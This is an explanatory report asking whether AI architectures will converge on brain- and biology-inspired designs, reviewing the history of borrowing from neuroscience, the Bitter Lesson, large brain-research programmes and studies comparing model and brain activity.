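# Will AI design converge on brain-inspired and biology-inspired architectures?

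## What does the convergence claim say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human or animal intelligence, such as holding a conversation or recognising a face. Most leading AI systems today are artificial neural networks, programs whose basic design comes from mathematical models of nerve cells from the 1940s. They still differ from brains in many ways, such as running on ordinary digital chips, doing most of their learning before release, and having no living parts.

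The convergence claim is a forecast that these differences will shrink in two stages. First, AI designs will become more brain-inspired, as engineers model them more closely on how nervous systems compute, learn and connect their cells. Later, designs will become biology-inspired, as engineers also model them on growth from a small set of genes, self-maintenance, immunity and evolution. In the strongest form of the claim, the later stage ends in computers made of living cells. Designers would supposedly follow this path because brain-like and life-like systems would be more useful, safer (less prone to do harm through their own errors or bad goals) and more secure (harder for an attacker to fool, steal or subvert).

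### Who holds it

No single published text seems to set out the whole argument. It has to be put together from people who hold parts of it.

The futurist John Smart comes closest to making this claim. Danaylov (2022), in *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*, reported that Smart and his co-author Nakul Gupta were writing a series of essays, *Natural Alignment*, arguing that smart, wise and safe AI will require both "deep neuromimicry" and "deep biomimicry". They use "deep biomimicry" to mean copying the way genes give rise to a body, including artificial versions of embryonic development. As Danaylov describes it, the thesis covers usefulness and safety but doesn't treat security separately, and it puts the two kinds of copying side by side rather than one after the other.

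Smart's wider philosophy separates evolutionary processes, which are experimental and diverge, from developmental ones, which converge on a predictable end, as an embryo does on an adult. He thinks that intelligence anywhere in the universe shows both. The Trajectory's podcast interview *John Smart* gives his stages, in order, as chemistry, biology, nervous systems and digital cognition. Life comes before brains in that sequence, so it doesn't directly support a forecast that engineers will copy brains first and the rest of life afterwards. Smart also doesn't expect the future to consist of living tissue. He writes of machines that grow more life-like but are "postbiological". He believes they are inevitable, but grants that little current science can prove or disprove this.

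Other people argue for one pressure at a time. On usefulness, *Question 5*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), argues that the brain computes where it stores information, which gives it efficiencies that today's processors cannot match. Some go further and argue that physics makes it hard for engineers to beat the brain's energy efficiency without copying its layout.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, makes the fullest case for using neuroscience to make AI safer. Its premise is that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, grasp what a speaker means and cooperate. Its proposals range from emulating the brain's architecture to fine-tuning existing models on recordings of brain activity and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect them. Only some of these would change how engineers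 design AI. A standard language model keeps its architecture when it is fine-tuned on brain recordings, so a good case for neuroscience in safety work is not automatically a case for convergence. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability) should draw much more on animal and human intelligence. It also observes that the most successful systems so far are based on a statistical paradigm rather than a biological one.

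The security pressure has the least support. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misreads them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, published an argument that researchers would solve an open problem in both security and safety if they could work out why brains resist these inputs and build the answer into AI. Devcon's *NeuroAI for AI safety*, the abstract of a conference talk, promises "more secure AI", but the risk it describes is powerful AI with the wrong goals, which most people would call a safety problem. *Brain-inspired computing* (2021) expects brain-like chips to improve security in small "edge" devices, such as sensors that process data on the spot, which are very different from the most advanced AI systems.

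### How today's systems work

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a number attached to that connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is a constant that shifts the total, and f can be as plain as "keep positive totals and turn negative ones into zero". The w's are the weights. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey of neuroscience and AI, contrast this approach with earlier AI, which wrote knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules. In a neural network the knowledge sits in the weights, and the largest models have many billions of them.

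Training sets the values of a network's weights. The network produces an output, and the training program measures its error. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new data.

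Most large language models, the programs that power chatbots, use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention scores how much each earlier piece matters to the current one and blends in information from those pieces in proportion to their scores. After many layers, the model gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. During training, the right answer is the piece that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and usually freeze its weights on release.

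Nearly all this work is multiplication and addition over very large tables of numbers. AI developers adopted graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video game graphics, because they do thousands of these operations at once. But a GPU stores the weights in memory, separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and has to fetch them. Engineers call machines with this separation "von Neumann" hardware, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists the separation as one reason AI is inefficient. In a brain, the connection between two cells both stores what the brain has learned and takes part in the computation.

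### Five levels of resemblance

Whether a machine is "like a brain" depends on where one looks, and it helps to keep five levels apart.

- Function is what the system does, seen from outside. Two systems match at this level if they respond to the same situations in much the same way, however they manage it.
- Internal representation is the pattern of activity inside the system while it works. A model and a brain match here if things that produce similar activity in one also produce similar activity in the other. A brain similarity score measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. A high score is no evidence that the model's goals are good.
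- Learning algorithm is the rule by which experience changes the connections, together with the wiring plan on which the rule operates. Backpropagation uses an error computed for the whole network, whereas a brain's connections change largely on the basis of signals available nearby. The wiring differs too: *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes current AI as mostly one-directional, while in the brain the connections running back from higher areas to lower ones are at least as numerous as those running forward.
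- Hardware is how the physical machine stores and moves information: whether memory sits with computation, and whether signals travel at every tick of a clock or only when something changes.
- Material is what the machine consists of, silicon or living cells.

Three systems show how these levels can vary independently. The first is a transformer running on GPUs. The second is a spiking neural network on a neuromorphic chip. Each unit in the network adds up incoming pulses and sends a brief pulse only when the total crosses a threshold, then resets. The chip keeps memory beside computation and uses little energy on units that aren't sending pulses. The third is a culture of living neurons grown over a grid of electrodes, which deliver input by electrically stimulating the cells and record their firing as output.

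| Level | Transformer on GPUs | Spiking network on a neuromorphic chip | Cultured neurons on electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Close to human over a wide range of language tasks | Usually narrow tasks, such as processing a sensor's signal | Very simple tasks only |
| Internal representation | Partial match with recorded brain activity | Depends on the training; spikes alone guarantee nothing | Uncertain: real cells, but without a brain's anatomy or a body's history |
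| Learning algorithm | Unlike: backpropagation, then frozen weights | Mixed: some use local rules, others a variant of backpropagation | Biological, though the experimenter supplies the feedback |
| Hardware | Unlike: memory apart from arithmetic | Like: memory with computation, signals only on events | Like in the tissue; an ordinary computer handles input and output |
| Material | Silicon | Silicon | Living cells |

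The transformer comes nearest to a human brain in what it does but is among the furthest from it in how it is built. The reverse is true of the dish of neurons. All three systems therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of brain-likeness, and a forecast that AI will become "more brain-like" means little unless it specifies the level at which AI will resemble the brain.

One objection is that the levels suit computers better than brains. In an interview with Physics World, Giacomo Indiveri, who directs the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, denies that the brain has any division between an abstract algorithm and the physical material that runs it, and concludes that engineers should design the two together. If he is right, the benefit that made the brain attractive could come from the fit between levels, and copying one level alone may not bring it. That would make the forecast more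 demanding. The levels would still be useful, because software and hardware are separate in today's machines, and the same trained weights can run on quite different chips.

### Three things called neuromorphic, or nearly

Electrical engineer Carver Mead coined "neuromorphic computing" in 1990, according to *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017), and people later applied the term to almost any neural network on non-von Neumann hardware. *Brain-inspired computing* notes that definitions vary by discipline. In this report, neuromorphic hardware means chips that copy features of nervous tissue, whatever program they run.

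Neuromorphic AI is a system whose main algorithms come from the brain, whatever chip it runs on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in answers published by The Conversation, describes it as having some elements taken from biology but not full biological realism. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, means much the same by "brain-like AGI", which *New version of intro to brain like agi safety* describes as an algorithm that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. Such an algorithm could run on GPUs. Conversely, ordinary AI models might run on neuromorphic chips. *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes a way to move them there using a technique that lets each spike carry several bits of data. If this works, hardware would converge on the brain without any change in the algorithms.

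Whole brain emulation is a software copy of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Bostrom describes how technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with microscopes. Image-recognition software would recover the map of connections, and researchers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron works and run the result on a large computer. He thinks this needs very advanced technology but no deep new theory. A neuromorphic AI, by contrast, need not share anyone's memories or values. Bostrom expects that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced a working emulation. He regards neuromorphic AI as an undesirable route because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* disputes that judgement.

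### Convergence, imitation and common descent

Convergence means that designs with different starting points come to share features because the same demands favour them. The textbook case is the camera eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses. Shankar and colleagues use the word more loosely when they describe neuroscience, AGI research and neuromorphic computing as converging on one research paradigm. Research fields can merge without their products changing much.

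Resemblance can also come from imitation. If an engineer puts memory beside computation because neurons do, the resemblance alone is no evidence that the task requires this feature. But if the feature survives years of competition against designs that were not based on brains, that suggests it is useful.

Common descent is the other alternative. Two language models from rival companies both use attention because both descend from the transformer of 2017, just as two species of bat both have wings because their ancestor did. Shared ancestry would therefore have to be ruled out for the 14 design traits that *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists as invented independently three or more times by different research groups. The paper counts five inventions each for attention, gating (letting a network control which signals pass) and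 three other traits. It also estimates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology. That estimate deserves little weight because it mostly reflects how few research groups there are. It compares roughly 20 major groups with millions of species, and a million divided by 20 is already 50,000. Research groups also read one another's papers, so their inventions are less independent than traits that evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates. Most importantly, the catalogue shows AI designs coming to resemble each other, and its links to biology are only analogies of function, such as comparing attention to the eye because both gather information selectively.

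Shared data can make brains and AI models appear to converge. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models learn from photographs of the world in which human eyes evolved. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) considers the sceptic's objection that brains and models learn similar features because they see similar images and solve similar problems. It replies that evolution, development and local learning on a tight energy budget are so unlike backpropagation with abundant computing power that a common result must reflect a common constraint. This counters the view that the resemblance is an accident of one training method, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, because the common constraint could simply be the data. A cleaner test would look for brain-like features in systems whose builders had not copied those features from neuroscience and whose training data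 contained little that humans had made or selected.

### When a pressure changes a design

Suppose that brains do have some attractive property. Engineers will not adopt brain-like designs on that account unless four conditions hold:

1. Developers or buyers value the property enough to pay for it, or a law obliges them to.
2. Brain-like designs actually have it.
3. No cheaper route supplies it.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of switching.

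Usefulness, safety and security must each meet all four conditions at a stated level, because a result about algorithms does not carry over to chips.

Whether brain-like designs would be safe is contentious, though it is easy to assume they would be. Baldi and Segerie, in *The parallels between natural and artificial intelligence safety*, start from the observation that human history shows natural intelligence is not safe, and that nature and human societies have had to surround it with layers of defence. If they are right, a designer who copied the brain without those defences would leave out what makes natural intelligence safer.

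Brain-like hardware looks most promising where low energy use matters most, but there are cheaper ways to save energy. Rager and Webster's summary, *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, judges that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from networks of self-assembling nanowires, a kind of neuromorphic device, than from conventional chips. It gives two reasons: industry has invested heavily in standard designs, and nanowire devices are still hard to manufacture. It does expect neuromorphic devices to be the first choice for specialised edge devices, where low energy use is most important. But *NeuroAI and Beyond* rates the neural processing units in modern smartphones as the state of the art in battery-powered AI. These chips are specialised for neural-network arithmetic and don't use spiking neurons, and the paper credits their efficiency to fierce market competition over cost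 and power.

In a hypothetical example, a company spends $10 million a year on electricity for its AI models. Brain-like chips would cut the bill to $2 million, but switching would cost $20 million in new software and equipment. The company would save $40 million on electricity over five years, so it should switch. Now suppose its engineers find a way to halve the bill on the existing chips at almost no cost. Brain-like chips would then save only a further $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years, which is too little to cover the cost of switching. A new design's advantage therefore has to hold against the conventional systems available when it is ready, and large budgets go into improving conventional chips.

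Internal representation is a partial exception. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that models match human brain activity more closely as they get better at their tasks, without anyone trying to produce the match. No one has to value or pay for a resemblance that arises from ordinary training, whereas someone has to decide to build learning algorithms, hardware and material differently.

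## How much has AI borrowed from neuroscience so far?

If engineers had regularly taken their best ideas from the brain, that would be a reason to expect them to do so again. People disagree about whether they did, partly because "inspired by the brain" can mean different things. Engineers may have built a finding from neuroscience into a machine. They may have reached an idea on their own, and neuroscientists may have later found something similar in the brain. Or someone may have noticed a likeness only after the machine was working. Only independent discovery counts as convergence, but borrowing still matters to the forecast because it would show that studying the brain helps engineers design AI.

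### The artificial neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that a nerve cell works as a logic device that is either on or off. Their model neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. For example, a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, switches on only when both are 1 if its threshold is 2 (logical AND), and when at least one is 1 if its threshold is 1 (logical OR). Networks of these neurons can evaluate chains of true-or-false statements.

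Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, added learning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces this to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. The perceptron followed Hebb only loosely. His idea is often summarised as "cells that fire together wire together", whereas the perceptron changed its weights when its answer was wrong. If it answered 0 and the correct answer was 1, it raised the weights on its active inputs, and in the opposite case it lowered them.

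This is a clear case of borrowing, and today's networks still use the weighted sum. But the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch-Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. The same article reports that an artificial network needs between five and eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. AI still got one of its most useful ideas from this drastically simplified model of a nerve cell, and the simplification did no obvious harm.

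### Convolutional networks

From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells" that respond to light in a particular place, and a hierarchy in which later cells respond to more complex features. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network based on this structure. His abstract compares the network's structure to Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual system (reproduced in the STATS 385 lecture slides, 2017). In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten digits, and its descendants, convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision.

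Convolutional networks took their broad layout from the brain, but not weight sharing, one of their most valuable features. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. If an image of 100 by 100 pixels feeds a layer of 10,000 units and every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has 100 million weights. If each unit connects only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, much as a simple cell responds to only a small part of the visual field, that falls to 250,000. If all the units also share the same 25 weights, the layer has 25 in total.

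The first of these savings follows the biology, but the second, sharing weights, contradicts it. Gershman (2024) points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that sharing weights assumes the cells in a layer are shifted copies of one another. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that they aren't. The patches the cells responded to varied in shape and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. The cells also differed in their response to motion and in which eye could drive them. Fukushima left all this out. Engineers had copied the general arrangement without the details that would have made the network harder to train.

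### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The best case of independent discovery comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Rewards often arrive long after whatever earned them, so the learner must work out which earlier situations were promising. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on this problem from the late 1970s and developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, which lets a system learn from changes in its own predictions without waiting for the final outcome.

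For each situation s, the learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward still to come. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things are going better than the learner predicted. It then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

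new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let V(light) start at 0. Because the light comes on unpredictably, we keep the prediction before it at 0 for simplicity.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
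| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |

On the second trial, the light brings no reward but raises the prediction from 0 to 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The juice then gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Over repeated trials, the error moves from the juice to the light, because only the light remains unexpected. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

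In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in monkeys, in midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't come, the cells fired less than usual.

This finding came years after Sutton and Barto developed their algorithm, so it was not their source. Gershman asks whether the source was instead the psychology of animal learning, which they knew well and wanted to explain. He compares their 1981 paper and 1990 chapter on conditioning. Both rest on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses TD learning. He argues that if the experiments had been enough to suggest the algorithm, it should have appeared in 1981. Between the two publications, the researchers slowly worked out the structure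 of the engineering problem.

This is good evidence that the demands of a task can lead engineers and evolution to a similar learning rule. It is slightly weakened because the algorithm was influenced by animal behaviour, though not by recordings of dopamine cells, and because the theory was already available when researchers interpreted those recordings. The similarity also covers only part of what brains and AI systems do. Etter (2025) notes in *The brain as a blueprint* that broadcast signals such as dopamine are probably not the main way the brain works out which connections to change. A language model's initial training on text doesn't use TD learning.

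### Attention, backpropagation and scale

The likeness between attention in a transformer and attention in a brain is weaker. *NeuroAI and Beyond* says that the transformer's version draws on the cortical principle that a brain must direct limited processing to the inputs that matter. But researchers introduced attention in 2014 to fix a problem in machine translation. Earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which was too small for long sentences. Attention gave the network access to the individual words.

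A standard transformer doesn't save resources this way either. It scores every earlier piece of text before giving most of them little weight, so a passage of 1,000 pieces needs about 500,000 scores in each set of attention calculations. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (2026) says that engineers did not derive attention from the brain circuits that direct human attention, but that the parallel may suggest useful hypotheses. It seems fairest to say that attention was likened to the brain after engineers had developed it.

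The transformer also moved away from the brain in one respect. Many earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and fed their own activity back into themselves, somewhat as brains do. Google researchers removed this loop to make better use of the hardware. The loop had forced the computer to process words in sequence. Without it, GPUs could process a whole passage at once during training, which made much larger models practical.

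Backpropagation draws even less on biology. Quanta Magazine describes it as not directly based in neuroscience, and it applies the chain rule from calculus. Etter gives several reasons why a brain probably couldn't run standard backpropagation. One is that the error signal has to travel backwards through exactly the same weights that carried the signal forwards, while the brain's connections generally run one way. Yet backpropagation made networks with many layers trainable, and every convolutional network and transformer mentioned so far depends on it.

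### Did most of the big ideas come from the brain?

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, by Anthony Zador and colleagues, argues that AI's major architectural ideas came from academic research, that most were "informed by neuroscience", and that industry "scaled them but did not generate them". The paper concludes from this that the next big idea is likely to come the same way.

Their list doesn't quite support this. They say that each item on it was an insight drawn from a specific neuroscience finding, but they also say that Sutton and Barto formalised the dopamine signal independently. On the evidence above, the artificial neuron and the convolutional network were borrowed, TD learning was not, and the case that attention was borrowed is weak. "Informed by" is also a low standard, since a finding can inform a researcher without affecting the result. Gershman concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration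 from the brain, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI into neuroscience.

A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Etter agrees with Zador that most breakthroughs were "somewhat inspired" by the brain, but points to a long history of unsuccessful attempts to build neuroscience into artificial networks. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the success rate is unknown. In the 2022 conversation *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou says the benefit of turning neuroscience directly into algorithms is "often marginal". He thinks the brain is more useful for suggesting which problems to attack, and that solving them usually takes mathematics and engineering. Even Hassabis (2017), a strong advocate of exchange between the two fields, grants in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that it had become much less common as both grew more complex.

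The best-known argument on the other side is Sutton's own. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have won by a large margin. In his examples, researchers built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, and then a simpler method with far more computing power overtook them. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

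The progress of language models since 2019 fits this account well, because much of it came from training transformers with more data and computation. But Sutton criticizes something slightly different from what Zador proposes. He warns against building in "how we think we think", meaning people's beliefs about their own reasoning and the knowledge they have gathered. A learning rule taken from the brain needn't contain either. Sutton also wants AI that can "discover like we can", which a brain-inspired learning algorithm might provide. He also notes that modern vision networks kept convolution.

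His argument does imply a hard test for any borrowed idea, which must keep helping as computation grows. The weighted sum has passed that test. Convolution has done less well. Google researchers showed in 2020 that a transformer with most of the convolutional structure removed could match the best convolutional networks on images, given enough training data. With less data it did worse. Structure from the brain may therefore help most where data or computing power is scarce, and the largest AI developers have the most of both.

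### What large brain-research programmes delivered

Two large public programmes tested more directly whether funding neuroscience improves AI. The larger was the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. Its founder, Henry Markram, had announced in 2009 that he would build a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, he gave three reasons: understanding ourselves, the limits of animal experiments, and the need for better treatments for mental disorders. Better AI was not among them, so it would be unfair to judge the project mainly on its contribution to AI.

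The Human Brain Project cost €607 million, including partners' contributions, and involved 155 institutions, according to its own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. It ended without the promised model of a whole human brain, but it produced more than 3,000 publications, as well as simulations of individual patients' brains that are meant to help surgeons predict the outcome of an operation. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that a panel of outside scientists judged the project very positively, but EBRAINS is the project's own research infrastructure and has an interest in saying so. The project's most direct product for AI was a neuromorphic chip. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) reports that a Dresden company is selling the resulting SpiNNaker2 computer for AI applications. No leading AI system is known to use a learning algorithm that the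 project discovered.

Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) is the fairer test, because its stated purpose was to improve AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, committed $100 million to it. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* describes a plan for three teams to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of brain, study how it computes, and use the findings to improve machine learning. The programme's head, Jacob Vogelstein, told Quanta Magazine (2016), "We want to revolutionize machine learning." IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* lists one-shot learning, or learning from a single example, among the programme's goals.

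The neuroscience in MICrONS succeeded. Its teams reconstructed a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, including thousands of cells and the connections between them. The AI results fell far short of a revolution, with IARPA reporting a first proof of concept for a "neurally informed algorithm" in mid-2019. In 2020, OpenAI showed that a large enough transformer could often pick up a new language task from one or a few examples in its prompt. Scaling therefore produced a version of the ability MICrONS was seeking before the brain map did, though a narrower one, because the model's weights don't change and it doesn't retain the examples after the conversation ends.

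It may be too early to dismiss these programmes. Hubel and Wiesel published their first results on simple cells in 1959. Fukushima's network came 21 years later and LeCun's 30 years later. Convolutional networks became famous 53 years later, in 2012, when one won an image-recognition contest. A map of the cortex could take as long to prove useful. But a delay of decades matters for a forecast about AI design, because conventional methods will keep improving in the meantime.

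### What experts expected

Before deep learning took over, many researchers expected the study of minds and brains to contribute more than it has. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several. These are the shares that chose some of the main options:

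| Research approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The study of the mind (cognitive science) | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI that has a body | 34.9% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Methods modelled on evolution | 29.0% |
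| Systems built on formal logic | 21.3% |

Today's leading systems combine neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey. The three options ranked above them all involve studying how minds or brains work, or designing a system around a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together, and none has contributed as much to today's leading systems. The result is more striking because the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 came only weeks before the first questionnaires went out.

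The ranking is weak evidence, however. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, so the gap between neuroscience algorithms and neural networks is about four people. Müller and Bostrom call the options "an eclectic mix" and say that the particular options matter little. The options also overlap, since somebody who ticked "artificial neural networks" may have been thinking of the brain.

Among respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

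## Do AI systems become more like brains as they improve?

AI could come to resemble the brain even if engineers never borrow another idea from neuroscience. If there are only a few good ways to recognise objects or understand sentences, training may find the same ones that evolution found. Researchers test this by comparing activity inside AI models with recordings from brains. These comparisons measure similarity between internal representations, so they provide little evidence about learning algorithms, hardware or material. Similarity rises as a model goes from useless to competent, but several studies find that it then levels off or falls.

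### How researchers compute a brain similarity score

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, use the standard procedure for language models, which has four steps:

1. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The researchers give the model the same sentences and note how active its units are. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity as a weighted sum of the units' activity.
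3. They use the formula to predict brain activity for new sentences, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
4. They divide this correlation by the "noise ceiling", an estimate of the best result that anyone could get from such noisy data. To find it, they measure how well other people's brain activity predicts that of a person they have left out.

Suppose the recordings come from one spot in the brain and the model has only one unit. On the first batch of sentences, the best formula turns out to be: brain response = 1 + 2 × unit activity. Four new sentences then give these results:

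| New sentence | Unit activity | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The formula correctly predicts that C and D will get stronger responses than A and B, but gets the order wrong within each pair. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is 0.6. If other people's brain responses predict this person's responses with a correlation of 0.75, the model's score is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

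### What a high score leaves open

A model can predict brain activity well without working like a brain, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that it works 80% like one. For example, a brain region might be more active during long sentences because it is working out their grammar. A unit in a model that only counts words would predict the region's activity quite well, although the two do different jobs. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers have no criterion yet for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation of this kind.

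Scores also depend on how researchers choose the new sentences. One widely used set of recordings covers passages on 24 topics. If sentences from the same passage appear in both the fitting and test sets, their shared context can improve the formula's predictions. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics for testing, the raw scores of trained models fell by half.

Even on this harder test, untrained models with random weights got about half the score of trained ones. The researchers traced this mainly to the way these networks combine information from several words. So part of a model's score comes from its basic design rather than its training.

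Other experiments suggest that the resemblance is more than an artifact of the method. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes one in which researchers used a GPT-based model to pick sentences that it predicted would raise or lower activity in the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond specifically to language. The sentences had the predicted effect in new participants. In another, researchers ran 18 language models through the test that neuroscientists use to locate this network. They found units that responded selectively to language, and disabling those units harmed the models' language skills far more than disabling random ones.

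*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concludes, probably correctly, that the models correspond to the brain's language network to some extent, but do not match it one-to-one.

### The case that better models are more brain-like

*Alignment between Brains and AI* makes the broadest case for convergence. It compares 630 models with the brains of four people. Of the models, 36 are language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and 594 are vision models with 1.33 million to about 1 billion weights. The people viewed thousands of photographs while in a brain scanner. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received a caption for each.

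Its measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of similarities, one from the brain and one from the model, without fitting a formula. If photographs of a dog and a wolf produce similar activity in the brain and also in the model, while a dog and a teapot produce different activity in both, the CKA score is high.

Among the language models, the correlation between this score and performance on a set of standard tests was 0.89. Among the vision models, the correlation between the score and accuracy at recognising objects was 0.53. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in performance that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for, which is 79% for the language models and 28% for the vision models.

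These correlations show that better models tend to have higher scores, but not that the scores are high. The 36 language models are also not independent of one another, because many belong to a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some are fine-tuned versions of others on the list. Their shared origins could explain part of the pattern.

The study claims that similarity to the brain rises before performance does. In the Pythia family of language models, similarity started to rise about 1% of the way through training and was stable by about 10%. Scores on two language tests reached half their final level only after that point. The paper suggests that brain-like representations may therefore be a necessary step toward better performance.

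The order of events doesn't show that similarity to the brain is necessary for better performance. Children grow taller before they learn algebra, but they don't need the height to learn it. To test whether similarity is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it and see whether performance suffered. Over the last 90% of training, the models also kept getting better at their tasks without becoming much more brain-like overall, and similarity declined in their middle layers.

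*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an experiment in which researchers pushed the internal activity of ten language models along directions that the models shared with human brain recordings. In the best case, this raised accuracy on reasoning problems by 13 percentage points. The result suggests that some brain-like features are useful, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

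The study's method limits what it can show about language. The participants were looking at pictures, not reading, and the language models most closely matched brain regions involved in emotion, memory and abstract thought. The similarity measure, CKA, may also be unreliable. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried it on recordings of people processing language, it gave similar scores whether the model was given the real sentences or random strings of text, and untrained models scored higher than trained ones. They did not test CKA on the recordings of people viewing photographs, and the convergence study found that a different kind of measure ranked the models in much the same way. But its language result would be more convincing if it also held for people who were reading or listening.

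### Vision models past the peak

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about vision. They used recordings of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps them recognise objects. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, more accurate models also predicted the neurons' responses better. The best models at that point explained roughly half the variation in the responses. Above that level, more accurate models made worse predictions.

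A second set of monkey recordings showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a model from 2023, beats people on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, but it matched the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small model from 2019.

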